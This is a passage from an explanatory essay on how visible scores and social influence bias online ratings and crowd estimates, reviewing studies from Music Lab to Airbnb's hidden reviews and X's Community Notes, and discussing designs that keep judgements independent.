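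A harder problem is that many people stopped rating. Of those who viewed a recommendation, 10% rated it when they couldn't see the average, compared with 4% when they could. Suppose ten professionals would privately rate an analysis with a visible average of 4.0. One would give it two stars, two would give it three, four would give it four and three would give it five. Their ratings would differ from the visible average by a mean of 0.7 stars. If only the four who agree with it rate, the difference falls to zero, although nobody has changed their mind.

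Botelho's best evidence for deference is that specialists resisted the influence of the visible score. The *Online Appendix for From Audience to Evaluator* counts someone as having demonstrated expertise if he had already submitted a recommendation for a stock in the same industry. A specialist has less reason to assume that others know better. But he may also be more willing to post a rating that contradicts everyone else's, so the finding does not fully settle whether non-specialists changed their ratings or kept quiet.

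### Friends and strangers

Some sites show the ratings of a user's friends as well as the overall average. This brings back some of the social pressure that anonymity removes, since friends may notice what the user writes. Friends' ratings may also be better evidence than strangers' ratings, because the user knows which friends share his taste.

Lee, Hosanagar and Tan (2015), in *Do I Follow My Friends or the Crowd*, studied film ratings on Flixster, a site where users could connect with friends. Friends' ratings always led to herding. The crowd's ratings led to herding for some films and the opposite for others, depending on how popular the film was. Users also gave higher ratings when more friends could see them, which suggests they were thinking about their audience.

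Sunder, Kim and Yorkston (2020) found in *What Drives Herding Behavior in Online Ratings* that the crowd influenced the average rater more than friends did. As raters gained experience, they gave the crowd less weight but kept following their friends. On Tripadvisor, too, people who had written more reviews followed the displayed average less. Chaves thought this might be because users there gain recognition for having their own opinions.

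In these two studies, friends may both have loved a film without either influencing the other, because people tend to choose friends with similar tastes. Using false votes avoids this problem. Researchers can try to adjust for similar tastes statistically, but the result may depend on how they do it. An earlier draft by Lee and colleagues described herding on friends' ratings as weaker than herding on the crowd's, while the published version emphasises that friends' ratings always induce herding.

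Muchnik and colleagues had better evidence. They assigned the false votes at random, so shared taste can't explain why those votes changed what friends did. Aral reports that users were quicker to follow a positive vote when a friend had written the comment, and quicker to defend the friend after a negative one. But these users were responding to a friend's comment, not to a friend's rating, so loyalty may explain their behaviour better than trust in the friend's judgement.

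### Opinion, anchoring and silence

Aral once went to rate a restaurant in Greenwich Village that he thought deserved three stars. Before rating it, he saw a stranger's five-star review beside the button, which praised the prices. By his own account, the review changed his opinion, and he gave the restaurant four stars. He could also have given it four without changing his mind, simply because he had just seen a five, and another diner who thought it deserved three might have decided not to rate it. All three reactions would leave the restaurant with a higher average than if nobody had seen the review.

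The second reaction is called anchoring: someone's estimate moves toward a number they have just seen, even if that number is uninformative. None of these studies isolates this effect. Anchoring can't easily explain the effect of the false up-votes, because users were choosing between up and down and had no number to estimate. It could explain some of the effect on Tripadvisor, where reviewers saw a star rating before giving their own.

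Two of Chaves's results count mildly against anchoring. The average was more prominent in Tripadvisor's phone app than on its website, yet people who reviewed by phone did not follow it more closely. This is only weak evidence, since people who review by phone may differ in other ways. Reviewers also followed the average more closely when it was based on more reviews, up to about 1,500. Pure anchoring should not depend on the number of reviews, because a 4.5 is the same number whether it comes from 20 people or 1,000. People who use the average as evidence should follow it more closely when more people contributed, and people who dislike contradicting a large group might do the same. A cleaner test of anchoring would show raters a number they knew was random.

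Selective rating, the third possibility, can raise or lower an average. If people who disagree with the average keep quiet, new ratings will reinforce the majority opinion. The researchers who tracked products on Amazon expected this, because earlier work had found that people are slower to voice minority opinions. They predicted that new ratings would be above the existing average for well-rated products and below it for badly rated ones.

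The study found instead that new ratings were less extreme than the existing average, and that the gap was larger for products that had started further from the middle of the scale. One explanation is that people who disagree with the average are more eager to rate because they have something to add. Another is regression to the mean, since a product with an unusually high average has probably had some luck, and its next ratings will tend to be more ordinary. Also, a product with 5.0 stars can't receive a higher rating. The study can't separate these explanations, but it doesn't support the idea that only people who agree with the average bother to rate.

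A small experiment by Nan Hu, Paul Pavlou and Jennifer Zhang shows how easily selection and influence are confused. They had 66 students rate a music CD from Amazon. The students' ratings clustered in the middle of the scale, while on Amazon five stars was by far the most common rating for the same CD. Hu and colleagues thought the ratings differed because people who buy a CD already expect to like it. Aral wrote to ask whether the students had seen earlier ratings, and learned that they hadn't. The Amazon raters had chosen to buy the CD and could also see earlier ratings, so either difference could explain the gap.

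### Whether herding is stronger when quality is hard to judge

People in laboratory experiments follow a majority more readily when they are unsure of the answer. If the same is true on rating sites, herding should be weak when people rate a meal they have just eaten and strong when they predict a share price. The results from Tripadvisor and the investment platform fit this pattern, but the two sites differ in so many other ways that the comparison proves little.

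Comparisons within a single site are somewhat better evidence. Botelho's specialists, who presumably found the recommendations easier to judge, resisted the visible average, and Sunder and colleagues' experienced raters gave the crowd's ratings less weight. But nobody assigned expertise or experience at random, and people who specialise in an industry or write hundreds of reviews may be more confident or independent to begin with. For direct evidence, an experimenter would have to vary how much people could learn about a product before rating it, as Baron and colleagues varied how long witnesses saw a face.

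Other results do not fit the idea that people follow a score more when something is hard for them to judge. Muchnik and colleagues found herding on comments about business but not on those about economics, though business does not seem harder to judge. Tourists on Tripadvisor probably know less about a restaurant than local people do, yet Chaves found that they followed its displayed average no more closely. He suggested that tourists may need the information more but care less about what other reviewers think of them, so the two motives cancel out.

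## What influence does to the crowd's answer

Most Tripadvisor reviewers shifted their ratings only slightly toward the displayed score. Even small shifts can make a crowd's average less accurate, because errors cancel out only when some are too high and others too low, and people who have seen the same score tend to err in the same direction.

### Why averaging works

In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported on a competition at a county fair, where about 800 people had guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, within 1% of the true weight (Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues, 2019, *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*). Some people guessed too high and others too low, and most of these errors cancelled out. Researchers call this effect the wisdom of crowds.

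Suppose n people each give a rating with variance σ² (the square of the standard deviation). If their errors are independent, the variance of the average is σ²/n. If each rating has a standard deviation of one star, the average of 100 independent ratings has a standard deviation of 0.1 stars.

Now suppose that any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they always match. The variance of the total then includes n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

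variance of the average = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] ÷ n

A smaller number of independent raters would produce an equally reliable average:

effective number of raters = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With a correlation of 0.1 between their ratings, 100 raters are about as useful as 9 independent ones (100 ÷ 10.9), and the standard deviation of the average rises from 0.1 to 0.33 stars. Someone comparing two people's ratings would probably not notice a correlation this weak.

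| Raters | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

However many people rate, the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 when the correlation is 0.1.

These formulas measure how much the average would change by chance if a different group rated the same thing. They leave out any error that all raters share. If everyone underestimates a meal by 200 calories, the average will be about 200 calories too low, even with a million raters whose other errors are independent.

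A visible score can easily produce a correlation of 0.1 between ratings. Suppose every later rater sees the same first rating and gives it a weight of one quarter and their own opinion a weight of three quarters. The correlation between two later ratings is then 0.25² ÷ (0.25² + 0.75²) = 0.1. Even though influence also makes each rating less variable, 100 of these ratings are only about as reliable as 15 from people who saw no score, because the first rater's error affects every later rating.

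Social influence can make people's answers correlated without making their average worse. If everyone in a group moves halfway toward the average of the group's first answers, their answers become much more alike, but the average stays the same. Influence changes the average only if it gives some people's answers more weight than others'. Whether this makes the average more accurate depends on whose answers gain weight.

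### The same songs in eight worlds

Ratings on a real website arrive only once, so nobody can see how differently things might have turned out. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, got round this by running the same market several times. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, most of whom came from a site for teenagers. Visitors chose songs to hear, rated each from one to five stars, and could then download it.

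The site randomly assigned some visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest entered one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads. Since the worlds had the same songs and the same kinds of visitors, any large differences between them had to come from chance and from visitors influencing one another.

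Salganik and colleagues ran this experiment twice. In the first version, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each visitor. In the second, visitors to the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded songs at the top.

Visible counts made success more unequal. Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs are downloaded equally often and approaches 1 if one song gets nearly all the downloads. In both versions, all eight worlds were more unequal than the independent group, and inequality was greater in the second version.

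Success also became less predictable. A song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group, and again the effect was stronger with the ranked column. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

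The difference between the two versions is hard to interpret because a ranked column makes the counts more noticeable and also puts popular songs where more people will look. Even in the grid, a high count may have led people to try a song without making them like it more. Either way, the download chart in any one world was a poorer guide to what people would have chosen on their own.

The main result does not seem to depend on the participants being teenagers. Salganik and Watts (2009) repeated the experiment with 2,930 people whose backgrounds and preferences were quite different, and found similar results. In another experiment, reported in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), false information about songs' popularity weakened the link between a song's appeal and its success. It also reduced the total number of downloads, so misleading counts can affect how many songs people download as well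 as which ones.

### Narrower but no more accurate

Since songs have no correct ranking, Music Lab can't show whether influence makes a crowd more or less accurate. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested this with questions of fact in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011). They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked each group six questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities had registered in 2006. Each student sat in a separate cubicle, answered every question five times, and earned money for each answer within 40% of the truth, with more for closer answers.

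Students answered two of the questions without seeing one another's answers. For two others, they saw the group's average after each round, and for the remaining two they saw everyone's answers. When students could see others' answers, the range of estimates narrowed sharply, but the group's error did not fall significantly.

An identity known as the diversity prediction theorem shows how these quantities fit together:

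(error of the average)² = average of the individual squared errors − variance of the estimates

Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 80, 100 and 150. Their average is 110, so its squared error is 100. The individual squared errors are 400, 0 and 2,500, which average about 967, and the variance of the guesses is about 867. The difference between these two figures is 100, which equals the squared error of the group's average. If all three people then adopt 110, the variance falls to zero and the average individual squared error falls to 100, but the group's squared error is still 100.

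Less diversity therefore doesn't have to make the crowd's answer worse. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, cites a reanalysis by Simon Farrell, which found that individual error fell in Lorenz and colleagues' experiment. Becker also argues that the experiment was too small to detect an improvement in the group's answer.

Lorenz and colleagues had a better case that influence harms someone who relies on the group for advice. If 12 experts give widely different answers, a decision-maker can see that they are unsure. Once the experts have influenced one another, they may all give similar answers that are just as wrong. When students could see others' estimates, the true answer was about one place further from the middle of the group's 12 ranked estimates. The students also became more confident, although their group's answer had hardly improved.

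The choice of average complicates the result. Lorenz and colleagues judged each group by the geometric mean, which gives huge guesses less influence, because a few of them pulled the ordinary average far too high. For the murders, the ordinary average of the first guesses was 838 and the geometric mean was 174, while the true number was 198. But the students in the condition with averages had seen the ordinary average. It probably pulled their low guesses upward, toward the truth, and Lorenz and colleagues suggest that this explains a slight fall in the group's error. With questions that people tend to overestimate, showing the ordinary average might have increased the error.

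In *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014), Gürçay, Mellers and Baron wrote that Lorenz and colleagues' result surprised them, because earlier research had found that people became more accurate when they received statistics or arguments from others. Their own experiment let people discuss their estimates in a text chat, and according to Becker, it also found that individuals improved.

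### When the right people hold firm

Influence can also improve the group's average if the people furthest from the truth move the most. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 90, 150 and 180, an average of 140. If they all move halfway to 140, the average remains 140. But if the first person stays at 90 while the other two move halfway, the guesses become 90, 145 and 160, and the average falls to about 132. This can happen even if nobody knows who is right, as long as more accurate people tend to change their guesses less.

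*The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) tested this in online groups of 40. Participants estimated things like the number of sweets in a jar, the calories in a meal or the percentage of people in a crowd wearing hats, and earned more for better answers. They answered once alone, then twice more after seeing an average of other people's answers.

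In 13 decentralised groups, each person saw the average answer of four others, so nobody had a larger audience than anyone else. In 13 centralised groups, one person saw the average answer of the other 39, who saw only that person's answer. Another eight groups revised their answers without seeing anyone else's. The table gives errors in standard deviations of people's first answers.

| Group | Error of the average, first answer | Error of the average, third answer |
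|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| No influence | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Centralised, central person on the right side | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Centralised, central person on the wrong side | 0.84 | 1.01 |

The "right side" means that the central person's first answer would pull the group's average toward the truth.

The average answer became more accurate in 12 of the 13 decentralised groups, although the spread of answers fell from 0.96 to 0.55 standard deviations. Individuals gained more, with their average error falling from 0.99 to 0.76. People whose first answers were less accurate made larger revisions, even after Becker and colleagues controlled for how far each person's answer was from the average they saw. The correlation was fairly weak (0.25), which fits the modest gain in the groups' accuracy.

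In the centralised groups, the result depended on whether the person at the centre happened to be accurate. Choosing a better person for the centre would have been difficult, because accuracy on one question barely predicted accuracy on another (correlations of about 0.03 to 0.04).

The group's average does not always improve, even when everyone has equal influence. In a later experiment on financial forecasts, described in Becker's 2018 dissertation, individuals again became more accurate but the group's average hardly changed. The forecasts may have been too noisy, or the groups too accurate to begin with, for a small gain to show. Individuals improve more reliably, because people who move toward the average of a varied group usually end up closer to the truth.

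### A running total from the start

Becker and colleagues' participants judged alone before they saw how others had answered. On most rating sites, people see the score first. Simoiu and colleagues tested this arrangement on a far wider range of questions, collecting about 510,000 answers from 1,707 people to 1,000 questions in 50 subject areas, including the dates of paintings, dog breeds, product prices and Academy Award winners.

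The researchers randomly assigned people to four conditions. One group saw no earlier answers, one saw the three most recent answers, and one saw three answers from the people who said they were most confident. The last group saw a running consensus, which was the median so far for numerical questions and the three most popular choices for the rest.

Without influence, the crowd did better than 66% of individuals on numerical questions and 60% on multiple-choice ones. When people saw the running consensus, the crowd's rank against those same uninfluenced individuals fell to 63% and 57%. The crowd also chose the correct option on 67% of multiple-choice questions, down from 72%. The other two displays had no significant effect on the crowd's rank.

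For numerical questions, the evidence that influence harms the crowd's answer depends on the measure. The crowd's average error was 22% of the correct answer without influence and 19% with the running consensus, which is slightly better. Average error can fall even as the crowd's rank worsens, because the crowd can drop a few places on many questions and still avoid some enormous errors. Simoiu and colleagues emphasise the ranks and report no test of the difference in average error. The evidence that a running consensus hurts is therefore clearer for multiple-choice questions.

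The harm came largely from bad early answers. The first three people to answer a question saw no earlier answers, so whether they started the crowd well or badly was luck. When they started it badly, crowds that saw the running consensus never fully recovered, while crowds that saw recent or confident answers did. Early errors stay in a consensus for a long time and lead new people to repeat them, but they soon drop off a list of the three latest answers.

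A running consensus therefore gives extra weight to early answers, much as the centralised groups did to the person in the middle. Muchnik and colleagues' false up-vote had the same advantage because it came first.

### Yes-or-no questions

People who estimate a number can compromise by moving partway towards each other's estimates, which isn't possible in a yes-or-no vote. If 60% of a committee favours building its own software and 40% favours buying it, no member can cast a vote that is 60% in favour of building, so anyone who gives way has to change sides.

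Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021), in *The Crowd Classification Problem*, asked 450 people whether a jar held more or fewer than 350 sweets, then showed each person ten invented answers and let them revise their choice twice. The share who switched sides was 4% when most of the ten answers agreed with theirs, 7% when the ten were evenly divided, and 30% when most disagreed. More than half switched when nine of the ten disagreed, but fewer than a quarter did in any other condition. This resembles Asch's finding that even one ally makes it much easier to resist a majority.

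Majorities tend to grow because people in the minority switch answers more often than people in the majority. Suppose 12 people in a group of 20 give the wrong answer. If 4% of the majority and 30% of the minority switch, about 0.5 people leave the majority and 2.4 join it, so it grows to about 14 on average. At the same rates, the majority would grow by the same amount if the 12 were right.

A mistaken majority may grow even when most people who are right refuse to switch. Suppose only 15% of the correct minority switch, and 6% of the mistaken majority do. On average, the majority still loses 0.7 people and gains 1.2. People in the majority see little reason to change their minds because they are surrounded by others who agree with them.

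If the switching rates stayed the same from round to round, the majority would settle at a share that depends only on those rates:

final majority share = minority's switching rate ÷ (minority's rate + majority's rate)

With rates of 30% and 4%, this is 88%. The formula doesn't contain the right answer at all.

The main experiment tested the prediction with 60 groups of 20, who voted on questions such as whether more than 60% of Americans thought that science and technology improved their lives. Everyone voted alone, then voted twice more after seeing the others' votes. In the 33 groups that started with a correct majority, the share of correct votes rose by an average of 9.3 percentage points. In the 26 that started with a wrong majority, it fell by 6.3 points. The remaining group was evenly split.

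Of the groups that changed, all 27 with a correct majority improved, while 17 of the 21 with a wrong majority got worse. In one group, 53% of people started with the wrong answer and 74% finished with it. One or two different votes at the start could have moved that group towards the right answer instead, but anyone who saw only the final vote would have thought the group was fairly sure.

People who were wrong switched more often than people who were right (21% compared with 13%). When people estimate a number, a difference like this can improve the average, as it seems to have done in the 2017 experiment, but it did not improve the votes.

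Discussing numbers before a vote doesn't reliably solve the problem. In one group from the 2017 experiment, people estimated the calories in a meal that contained 729. After discussion, their average rose from 435 to 466, closer to the true figure. But if they had been asked whether the meal had fewer than 600 calories, the share wrongly answering yes would have risen from 74% to 84%. Some people who had guessed more than 600 moved toward the others and ended up below 600, while many of the low guesses rose but stayed below it.

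Becker, Guilbeault and Smith show that the majority should grow in such cases unless the dividing line falls between the group's first median and its final average. In three earlier datasets, including Lorenz and colleagues', only 21% of individual estimates fell in that range. The rule correctly predicted whether the majority would grow or shrink in about 76% to 84% of the cases they examined.

### When influence helps, and where hard questions fall

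Influence is most likely to improve the crowd's answer when people estimate a number, answer on their own first and have roughly equal influence on one another. The average can then become more accurate if the people who know more change their estimates less than others do. Influence is most likely to make the answer worse when everyone sees early or prominent answers, or when people vote and the first majority is wrong.

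Equal influence is not enough to ensure that a group's answer improves. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of a network's structure depended on how people's first estimates were distributed. A prominent person can improve a group whose average starts far from the truth, if that person is closer to it. When the group's average is already good, the same amount of influence can do more harm to its accuracy.

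The effect of influence also depends on what people see. In an experiment that Simoiu and colleagues describe, participants guessed the number of sweets in a jar. Seeing the previous guess, the average guess or a random guess led people to overestimate, but seeing the best guess so far made the crowd accurate. Showing people the best guess requires someone who knows the answer or can at least tell which guess is closest.

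Social influence does more harm when questions are hard. People who are unsure are more likely to make the same error, and they give more weight to others' answers, so an early mistake spreads further. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, note that groups are often good at judging weights or counting objects in a container, but can be far off when a task requires memory or mental arithmetic. Sharing estimates then moves people even closer to the group's mistaken answer.

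The first majority is also less reliable on harder yes-or-no questions. If 21 people vote independently and each has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right about 97% of the time. If each has a 55% chance, the majority is right only about 68% of the time. On a misleading question, where each person has a 45% chance, this falls to 32%. Influence tends to enlarge the majority in all three cases. Simoiu and colleagues cite experiments by Asher Koriat in which group discussion improved accuracy when individuals did better than chance and reduced it when they did worse.

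Some of Toyokawa and colleagues' players stopped copying when the slot machines became hard to tell apart, so difficulty does not always lead to herding. Lorenz and colleagues found that influence did less harm on easier questions, and suggested that the damage is greatest within a certain range of difficulty. When everyone knows the answer, influence can change little. On moderately difficult questions, people can guess but don't know enough to resist the influence of others, and a small early lead for one answer can grow into what looks like a confident consensus.

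A group facing a hard question usually can't tell whether influence will improve its answer, because that depends on whether the first majority is right, and the group doesn't yet know that. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith looked for a way to predict the effect on a particular vote and, for the same reason, did not find one.

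## Designing ratings that keep judgements independent

A site usually can't tell in advance whether social influence will help, so the cautious choice is to collect people's opinions before they can influence one another. If raters have already seen a score, the site can still try to correct for its influence, or combine the ratings using a method that does more than count them.

### Asking first and showing later

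The most direct remedy is to ask for a private rating before showing any score. This blocks both informational and normative influence and gives raters an opinion of their own to stick to. Deutsch and Gerard's participants followed the majority far less often when they had first written down their own answers.

The site could then show the score, invite the rater to revise, and store both answers. Averaging the first answers would keep the crowd's judgement independent. The revised answers would often be better individually, since people in Becker and colleagues' experiments became more accurate after seeing what others thought. Comparing the two would also show how much seeing the score changes people's ratings.

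Asking people twice takes longer, and some will give up. It also can't make a diner forget the 4.5 stars that brought him to the restaurant. When people choose by score and rate later, hiding the score on the form only removes the last reminder. The method is better suited to judgements people make on the spot, such as whether a comment is useful.

### Hidden scores and simultaneous reviews

A site can also hide the score from everyone until several people have rated. The home-rental site Airbnb shows a home's average only after three guests have rated it, according to its *Why reviews matter* (2025). This stops a single unlucky or malicious rating from becoming the score everyone else sees.

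An average of three ratings is imprecise, though. If single ratings have a standard deviation of one star, the average of three independent ratings has a standard deviation of 0.58 stars, and it takes 25 ratings to reduce this to 0.2. Later guests who follow an average of three are partly following chance. Waiting for 25 ratings before showing a score would give raters a more reliable score to follow, but travellers would have no score to choose by in the meantime, and new hosts might lose bookings.

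Airbnb also hides reviews to reduce the fear of retaliation. Guests and hosts review each other, and until 2014 each review appeared as soon as its author submitted it. When Airbnb changed the rule, VentureBeat reported that people had worried an honest review would bring an unfairly critical one in return.

Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, tested the new rule on trips that ended in May and June 2014. In the control group, reviews still appeared at once. In the treatment group, Airbnb hid each review until both sides had submitted theirs or the time for reviewing had run out. Holtz and Fradkin (2020), in *Tit for Tat?*, give the relative changes:

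| Effect of hiding reviews on how often people… | Guests | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| submitted a review | +2% | +10% |
| wrote something negative | +12% | +17% |
| gave three stars | +17% | +28% |
| gave two stars | +12% | +28% |
| gave one star | −31% | −11% |

Mild criticism became more common and the harshest ratings became rarer, as one would expect if some people had been holding back for fear of retaliation and others had been retaliating. Hiding reviews also made people curious. Once one side had written a review, the other could read it early only by writing their own, and hosts became 74% more likely to write one within a day.

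The effect on scores was tiny. Guests' average rating fell by 0.25%, about a hundredth of a star, and the share of five-star ratings fell from 74% to 73%. Fradkin and colleagues found no reduction in adverse selection, where poor hosts or guests do well because others can't identify them.

The experiment tested one kind of normative influence, the wish to please or punish one other person. It did not test herding, because guests in both groups could see a home's existing average before they booked. The experiment is good evidence that people write more frankly when the other side can't answer back, but it doesn't show that hiding an average would change their ratings. Airbnb's rule remains in force, with a 14-day limit, according to a July guide for hosts by Hostfully (2026).

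More negative reviews are not necessarily more accurate. Mantica, in *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews*, notes that guests' and hosts' reviews of each other also became less alike, which does suggest more independence. But in a second experiment, Airbnb offered some guests who had not yet written a review a $25 coupon to write one. They wrote 70% more reviews, and the share with five stars fell by eight percentage points. Yet *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* reports that these extra reviews were less closely related to quality than ordinary ones. Paying for reviews can bring out opinions that people would have kept to themselves, but some of those opinions may be weakly held.

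### Order, spread and confidence

Random display order mainly prevents popular items from getting all the attention. In the Music Lab experiment, success was less unequal when songs appeared in a random grid than in a ranked column, though order may not have been the only reason. Random order also makes readers look through more poor items to find a good one. A site could limit this by randomising the order for a small share of visitors and giving their ratings more weight.

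Showing the full spread of ratings gives readers information that an average leaves out. A restaurant with only four-star ratings averages 4.0, and so does one where three quarters of diners gave five stars and the rest gave one. The spread might also weaken normative pressure, since a disappointed diner can see that others were disappointed too, much as an ally helped Asch's subjects resist the majority. But showing the spread is unlikely to keep ratings independent. In Lorenz and colleagues' study, students' answers moved closer together even when they saw everyone's answers, and Chen and colleagues' participants changed their judgements more often after seeing how opinion was divided.

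When a judgement is difficult, a site can ask raters how sure they are and give less weight to those who were guessing. Results in Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, imply that weighting votes by confidence produced about 15% fewer errors than a simple majority on 290 questions. The gain is limited because people who share a misconception may feel as sure as those who know better. Raters should also state their confidence before seeing a score, because the score can make them more confident.

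### Adjusting for the score a rater saw

If a visible score has already influenced the ratings, a site can try to subtract its effect. Rearranging the simple herding formula, in which the visible score has weight w, gives:

own opinion = (rating − w × visible score) ÷ (1 − w)

If w, the weight people give to the rating they see, is 0.2, then people who saw 4.5 stars and gave 3.3 on average had an average opinion of (3.3 − 0.2 × 4.5) ÷ 0.8, or 3.0 stars.

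The site must know what score each person saw and have a good estimate of w, which it could get by hiding the score from a random tenth of raters and comparing their ratings with everyone else's. If the estimate is wrong, the corrected average will be wrong too. For example, if w is really 0.05, the same ratings imply an average opinion of 3.2 stars. In Chaves's results, w is about 0.2 for reviewers from the least individualistic countries and near zero for those from the most individualistic, so a single correction would be wrong for many reviewers. Dividing by 1 − w also magnifies the random differences between ratings.

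No formula of this kind can recover the opinions of people who didn't rate. If the only people who rate are those who agree with a displayed score of 4.0, they all give four stars, and the formula leaves their ratings at four whatever the value of w. Hiding the score until people had rated might have led the others to rate too.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Keeping votes independent doesn't help when most people start with the same mistaken belief. Prelec and colleagues proposed a method for such cases. Each person answers a question and predicts how other people will answer. The method then chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that is more popular than people predicted.

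Suppose 65% of people answer "yes", but people predict on average that 75% will. "No" gets 35% of the votes, more than the predicted 25%, so the method selects "no" even though most people voted "yes".

The reason is that people's predictions depend on what they think might be true. For example, a common misconception might lead 65% of people to say yes if the right answer were no, while 87% would say yes if it were yes. People who know both percentages but not which one applies predict something in between. If they start with even odds and treat their own answer as evidence, Bayes's rule leads those who said yes to predict about 78% and those who said no to predict about 71%. When the right answer is no, the average prediction is about 75%, higher than the 65% who actually say yes.

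The method therefore assumes that each answer is more popular when it is right than when it is wrong, and that people have a fair idea of how votes would divide in each case. For their main example, Prelec and colleagues asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes and expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who said no, probably because they knew the capital is Harrisburg, expected to be in the minority.

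Prelec and colleagues also proved that no method using only votes and confidence can always find the right answer, even if everyone reasons perfectly. They constructed two questions that look identical until people predict the vote:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who vote no | 83% | 83% |
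| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Right answer | No | Yes |

In tests on 490 items, the surprisingly popular method made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where most predictions were close to an even split and so could seldom overturn the majority. The method also helped with the prices of artworks. Most people know that expensive works are rare, so they guess low. A panel of professionals deciding by majority vote would recognise a $100,000 work as worth more than $30,000 only about 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular method could choose the higher price with about a quarter of the votes.

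The "surprisingly popular" method, which picks the answer that more people choose than predicted, fails when the available evidence is misleading, because it can only find the answer which that evidence best supports. It can also fail when people misjudge how others will answer. If yes is right and 65% choose it, but people expect 75% to choose it, the method rejects the majority's correct answer. People can also cheat by predicting that few others will choose the answer they want to win, although Prelec and colleagues describe a scoring system that rewards honesty.

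The method also depends on hiding the votes so far, because people who see them can copy them as their prediction, and then no answer will be surprisingly popular. It needs a question with a right answer, so it can't improve an average of how much diners enjoyed their meals.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, deals with shared error differently. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta, which runs a similar system, gives the example of three people who rate notes on football videos. Alex and Harshita usually agree, and Maria usually disagrees with both. If all three find a new note helpful, Maria's rating is the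 most informative.

Community Notes began in 2021 as Birdwatch. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, explain that an early version recommended a note if 84% of its ratings were "helpful". The present approach, known as bridging, replaced vote-counting on 28 February 2022, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). It predicts every rating with this formula:

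predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to call notes helpful, i_u is the rater's leniency, and i_n is the note's helpfulness. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, f_u, by the note's viewpoint, f_n, and is positive when they match. The algorithm estimates all these numbers from past ratings, so nobody has to state their politics. It then uses only i_n, which must reach 0.4 in the main version of the rule.

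To see how this differs from counting a majority, suppose 80 people from one camp and 20 from the other rate two notes.

| | Helpful, camp of 80 | Helpful, camp of 20 | Helpful, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90% | 10% | 74% |
| Note B | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Note A wins a majority count, but the formula ranks Note B higher. If the camps have viewpoints of +1 and −1, and μ and everyone's leniency are zero, Note A needs a helpfulness of 0.5 and a viewpoint of 0.4 to produce average ratings of 0.9 and 0.1. Note B has a helpfulness of 0.7 and a viewpoint of zero. The size of the camps makes no difference here, so 800 more people from the larger camp would not help Note A. The real algorithm also penalises large values, more heavily for helpfulness than for viewpoint, so it attributes agreement to a shared viewpoint where it can.

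Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter (now X) tested the method in surveys of Twitter users. People of different political affiliations found the notes it chose more helpful than those chosen by the older kind of rule, and the notes improved readers' understanding of misleading posts. Bridging will not catch a mistake that both camps share. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that X also still places everyone on a single line. The main formula can therefore miss a shared bias unrelated to that division.

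The Community Notes algorithm does not keep the ratings independent. Contributors can see a note's status, so they don't rate entirely blind. In the version Wojcik and colleagues describe, a note with fewer than five ratings had no verdict, but anyone who rates a note after X has displayed it knows that earlier raters approved of it.

In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) studied 43,782 displayed notes and found that the number of ratings rose sharply once a note appeared. Contributors whose views resembled the note author's became more supportive, while those with opposing views became more negative, a split that simple herding would not explain. About 30% of the notes later lost their helpful status and disappeared. A visible verdict may provoke opponents, but display also brings a note to a much larger audience, so some of the change probably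 comes from different people rating it.

X also rewards agreement with the final verdict. Since September 2022, contributors have gained points when they rate a note before it has a status and the note later gets the status they chose. They lose points if it gets the opposite status, and new contributors need at least five points to write notes, as Social Media Today reported. Rewarding early ratings encourages people to judge before they can see a verdict, but also to guess what others will think.

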